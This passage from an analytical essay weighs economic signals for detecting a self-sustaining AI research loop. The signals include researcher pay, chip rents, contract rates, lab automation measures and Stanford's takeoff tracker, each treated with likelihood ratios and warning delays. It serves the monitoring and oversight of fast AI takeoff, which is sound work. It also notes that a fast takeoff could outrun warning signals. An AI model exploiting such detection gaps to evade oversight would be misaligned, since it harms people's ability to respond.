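Another signal might appear with probability 0.6 if there is a loop and 0.1 if there isn't. It would appear in 60 of the cases with a loop and 90 of those without, so seeing it raises the chance of a loop to 60/150, or 40%. Not seeing it lowers the chance to about 5%. This signal detects no more loops than the price index does, and is better only because it rarely appears when there is no loop.

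### False alarms and misses

Of the 510 price falls in the table, 450 are false alarms. For example, a company might release a cheap model that writes competent product descriptions. Copywriters' rates would collapse, even though the model is no better at AI research than the one before.

The 40 loops without a price fall are misses. They could happen if a laboratory automated its research with a model it hadn't released.

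An observer could reduce false alarms by ignoring small price changes. Suppose the probability that prices fall by more than 30% in a year is 0.2 if there is a loop and 0.05 if there isn't. Seeing such a fall would raise the chance of a loop from 10% to 31%, but an observer who relied on falls that large would miss four loops out of five.

It is better to look at what laboratories buy. A model can change how many researchers, contractors and chips its owner wants even while it is unreleased and so can't compete with translators.

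### The pay of AI researchers

Researchers' pay could rise for a long time before it fell. In an invented example, a project takes a researcher 100 hours: 80 on engineering and 20 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. The project is worth $20,000 to the laboratory after the cost of chips, so the laboratory can pay up to $200 an hour.

AI then takes over the engineering at negligible cost. The researcher can finish five projects in the same 100 hours, and each hour is worth up to $1,000. Later, AI learns to do the remaining 20 hours of work on each project equally well for $50 an hour. The laboratory then has no reason to pay a person more than $50 an hour, even if it is doing more research than ever.

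In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the number of researchers. They expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, and laboratories may keep hiring while human tasks, such as setting the direction of research, delay the rest of the work. They also think the gap between the most and least productive researchers may widen, because some people use AI much better than others. Salaries are a rough measure of that gap.

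Pay rises in the middle stage only if the laboratory has enough chips. Suppose it used to run 100 projects a year, which took 10,000 hours of human work, and it has chips for only 200. Once AI does the engineering, 200 projects take 4,000 hours of human work. The laboratory could then cut jobs or pay before AI has learned to choose research questions. This is more likely in a software-only takeoff, because the stock of chips is fixed.

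Researchers' pay can also rise without help from AI, because laboratories have more money to compete for the same people. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The value of any pay researchers receive in shares also changes with the share price.

The available evidence fits more than one stage. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's own figure for the second quarter was eight times. Such a large jump in one quarter is better evidence that code volume is a weak measure than that engineers' time became more valuable. Anthropic has hired fewer junior technical staff, as expected in the first stage of automation, but other employers have also hired fewer young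 programmers. The official pay figures stop at May 2025.

A fall in researchers' pay would be more informative if laboratories were still increasing their research budgets, because that would rule out an ordinary slump. But pay might not fall until AI had already replaced the researchers, so the warning could come late.

### Machine-learning contract work

Contractors do defined pieces of machine-learning work, such as writing the sparse-attention code in the earlier example or making it run faster on a particular chip. These jobs have a specification and often a measurable result, so AI should lower their price before it lowers the pay of people who choose research questions. Contractors' rates could fall even if a laboratory kept the model for internal use, because that laboratory would stop ordering the work.

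The closest price evidence is the Upwork study by Chin and colleagues, which found almost no difference in posted hourly rates between jobs that involved AI and similar jobs that didn't. But many jobs that involve AI don't involve machine-learning research, so these rates could stay flat even if the price of research code fell sharply.

As with IT outsourcing, the main alternative explanation for a price drop is commercially available coding agents. Comparing similar jobs partly controls for this. If the price of a standard machine-learning job fell by 40% and the price of an equally difficult web-development job by 35%, at most five percentage points of the drop would be specific to machine learning. Even that difference might only mean that the commercial agents had been trained on more machine-learning tasks.

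### Expert work bought to train models

AI companies pay programmers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write practice problems for models and grade the models' answers. A research loop could raise or lower the price of this work. Faster research might use up practice problems more quickly, which would raise demand for experts. But demand would fall once AI could write and grade the problems itself. Reed's example of an engineer who spends a week on each training exercise suggests that people still do a good deal of this work.

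The mix of experts may be more informative than their average rate. If a laboratory kept buying problems about chip code but stopped buying problems about contract law, it might be concentrating on the skills that AI research needs, which is the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. But it might instead have stopped because it already had all the legal problems it could use.

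Laboratories can replace experts without automating research, by training on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other laboratories collecting answers for training. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is roughly $2 billion, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of it paid for training material. Experts' rates also depend on their other options. A lawyer who has just lost her job may accept less for grading answers, whether or not the laboratory has automated any research.

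### Chip rental

A research loop should raise the price of renting a chip, since each chip could run better AI researchers. But better algorithms also mean that the same job needs fewer chips, which should lower the rental price. Which effect is larger depends on how much more AI work people want as it gets cheaper.

Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient while the stock of chips stays fixed. The chips can then do twice as much AI work, and the price of that work has to fall until buyers want all of it. The table shows the result for two elasticities of demand.

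| Elasticity of demand for AI work | Change in the price of AI work | Change in chip rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −29% | +41% |
| 0.5 | −75% | −50% |

With an elasticity of 2, the price of AI work falls to 71% of its old level, but each chip does twice as much work, so it earns 1.41 times what it did before. A research loop would probably increase demand for AI work, which would tend to raise rents, but a fall in rents wouldn't rule the loop out.

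There are signs that chips are scarce. When customers want more than Anthropic's chips can supply, the company rents extra computing power for short periods, usually at a higher price per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. In the spring, Todd thought the price of computing power might be rising.

Commercial demand could explain all of this. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025. A company that earns five times as much per dollar of computing can afford much higher rents even without a research loop. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts industry-wide annualised AI revenue at $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier.

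Supply is changing quickly too. Five large technology companies invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before, according to Understanding AI. In a real takeoff, new chips would keep arriving and could hold rents down while software progress accelerated.

Long contracts also hide much of the market. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google for chips until 2033, so a change in this month's rents would not change that price. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI may be more revealing, because either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. A large rise in rents by then would give SpaceXAI a reason to ask for more money, and a fall would give Anthropic a reason to ask for a discount.

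### Putting the signals together

Comparing researchers' pay with chip rents rules out some other explanations. Laboratories bid up both in an investment boom, and both fall in a slump. When AI replaces researchers, their pay should fall while chips stay valuable, because the chips now do the researchers' work. If pay fell by 30% and rents rose by 30%, researchers' hourly pay would fall by 46% relative to the hourly rent of a chip.

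A sudden chip shortage could have the same effect, since laboratories with too few chips have less for researchers to do. The observer would also need to check that chip deliveries hadn't dropped.

The table gives guessed probabilities for each signal over one year, again starting from a 10% chance of a self-sustaining loop. The guesses reflect the rival causes above.

| Observation | Probability with a loop | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a loop if seen | Chance of a loop if not seen |
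|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad prices fall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| Researchers' pay rises | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Rates for expert training work fall | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 13% | 9% |
| Chip rents rise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 13% | 6% |
| Machine-learning contract rates fall | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Researchers' pay falls while chip rents rise | 0.2 | 0.03 | 6.7 | 43% | 8% |

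Only the last signal would change many minds, and it would miss four loops in five during the year.

Combining weak signals helps less when they share a cause. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 2.25, which would raise the chance of a loop from 10% to 20%. But if one new coding agent lowered both contract rates and the price of general coding, the second fall would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

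### Measures that aren't prices

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI R&D and what effects this has had. The table lists five that are relevant to a research loop.

| Measure | Expected change as AI takes over research | Rival causes | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste | Laboratories; governments, as industry totals |
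| How researchers spend their time | Less coding and experimenting, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Laboratories |
| How laboratories divide their computing power | More for AI used in-house, relative to AI sold to customers | Customer demand, pressure from investors | Laboratories; governments, as industry totals; outsiders, roughly |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Numbers may hold up and then fall; the spread widens | Funding, the job market, changes of strategy | Laboratories; outsiders can estimate numbers from sites such as LinkedIn |
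| What AI may do without human approval | The list gets longer | Rules that staff don't follow in practice | Laboratories |

Laboratories could easily publish computing's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, because they already track research costs for budgets and tax. But the share is harder to interpret than to publish. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on computing, so computing's share is 75%. If it spends another $3 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 86%. If it instead replaces half of its staff with AI that costs $500 million to run, the share rises to 88%. The two results are almost the same, although only the second involves automation.

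Computing's share could even fall early in a loop. If AI made researchers so valuable that the laboratory's pay bill doubled to $2 billion, the share would drop to 60%.

Published accounts only approximate this measure. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or 58%, on computing and infrastructure in 2025. But these figures cover the whole company, including the chips that serve customers.

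How researchers spend their time is more direct evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and reviewing its output would, in their view, be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking that researchers do away from their desks, and staff might object to it over privacy.

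The split of computing power between in-house use and sales may be the best of the five for detecting a loop, because it helps to separate automation from company growth. It is also among the figures that laboratories most want to keep secret, since rivals could learn about their resources and productivity from it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

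All these measures can miss the most important step. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting its direction, limited the pace. If that task took 2% of the hours, automating it would raise the automated share only from 98% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that such a small change could accompany a dramatic acceleration. They also note that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company that wanted to impress investors would have an incentive to overstate it, so outsiders would need to check the numbers.

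### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public Transformation Tracker, formerly the Takeoff Tracker, already monitors for a related kind of takeoff, explosive economic growth driven by AI. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the tracker's 12 indicators, three of which came from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus.

The indicators cover growth in output and productivity, real interest rates, capital's share of income, the importance of computers and software, and energy use. Two less familiar indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. One covers electronics, and the other covers whichever industry has the highest share. If that share reached 100%, machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without human labour.

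The tracker classifies each indicator in four steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the indicator stays around its 2010 trend level.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages.
4. It counts the result as mild evidence if the indicator is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, as strong evidence from the 95th percentile, and as contradictory evidence at or below the 20th. Anything else is neutral.

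The 1 July 2026 version of *Tracking the economic singularity* classifies six indicators as neutral, four as showing mild evidence of transformation and two as showing strong evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In May the counts were seven, three and two, according to the lab's research note. The difference is real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild evidence.

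Six of the 12 indicators were above neutral. If every indicator had merely varied around its 2010 level, about 2.4 would have passed the 80th percentile by chance. But the method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, a deliberate choice by the lab, which treats persistence as evidence of transformation. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets. Both were rising long before language models existed, so for somebody trying to detect a recent research loop, they have a likelihood ratio close to one.

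Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could rise before any growth appeared. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more. But rates could also rise because technology companies are borrowing to build data centres. According to Understanding AI, investment by the five large technology companies equalled 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026.

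The tracker can't distinguish a software-only takeoff from one that depends on building more chips. Several of its indicators, such as electricity generation and the share of computers in business equipment, would respond mainly to the chip buildout. A loop that ran on existing chips could leave these indicators unchanged.

### How late would the warning be?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, writes in its research note that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators". But the tracker is designed to measure economic effects instead of more speculative early signs, so it can detect those effects only after they appear. Chan and colleagues likewise concede that many of their measures record automation that has already happened.

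Averaging over a year adds to the delay. Suppose growth in one indicator jumps from 2% to 10% and stays there. Six months later, its one-year average is 6%. If the figures take another two months to publish, the public sees only half of the change eight months after it happened.

A fast takeoff could be over by then. In the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's toy example, software improves 16-fold in under six months. Even the less extreme case in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where three years of progress happen in less than one year, leaves little time to act on a change that happened eight months earlier.

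Other data vary widely in how late they arrive. The payroll figures that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released in June 2026 ran to April, a delay of about two months. In November 2026, the latest official figures on pay by occupation were 18 months old. Anthropic published its August automation figure in September. Chip rental quotes and real interest rates are available almost immediately, but other factors also strongly affect both.

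These delays matter less if a takeoff takes five years. Researchers could then compare several rounds of pay data, and contracts would have time to expire. The broad price index would also have more time to respond, although ordinary adoption of AI would be lowering prices over the same period.

In a fast takeoff, the absence of a signal would at first be only weak evidence against a loop. The better of the two signals introduced at the start appears within a year with probability 0.6 if there is a loop and 0.1 if there isn't. Suppose delays reduce these probabilities to 0.15 and 0.025 for the first three months. If the signal appeared in that time, it would still raise the chance of a loop from 10% to 40%. If it didn't, the chance would fall only to about 9%.
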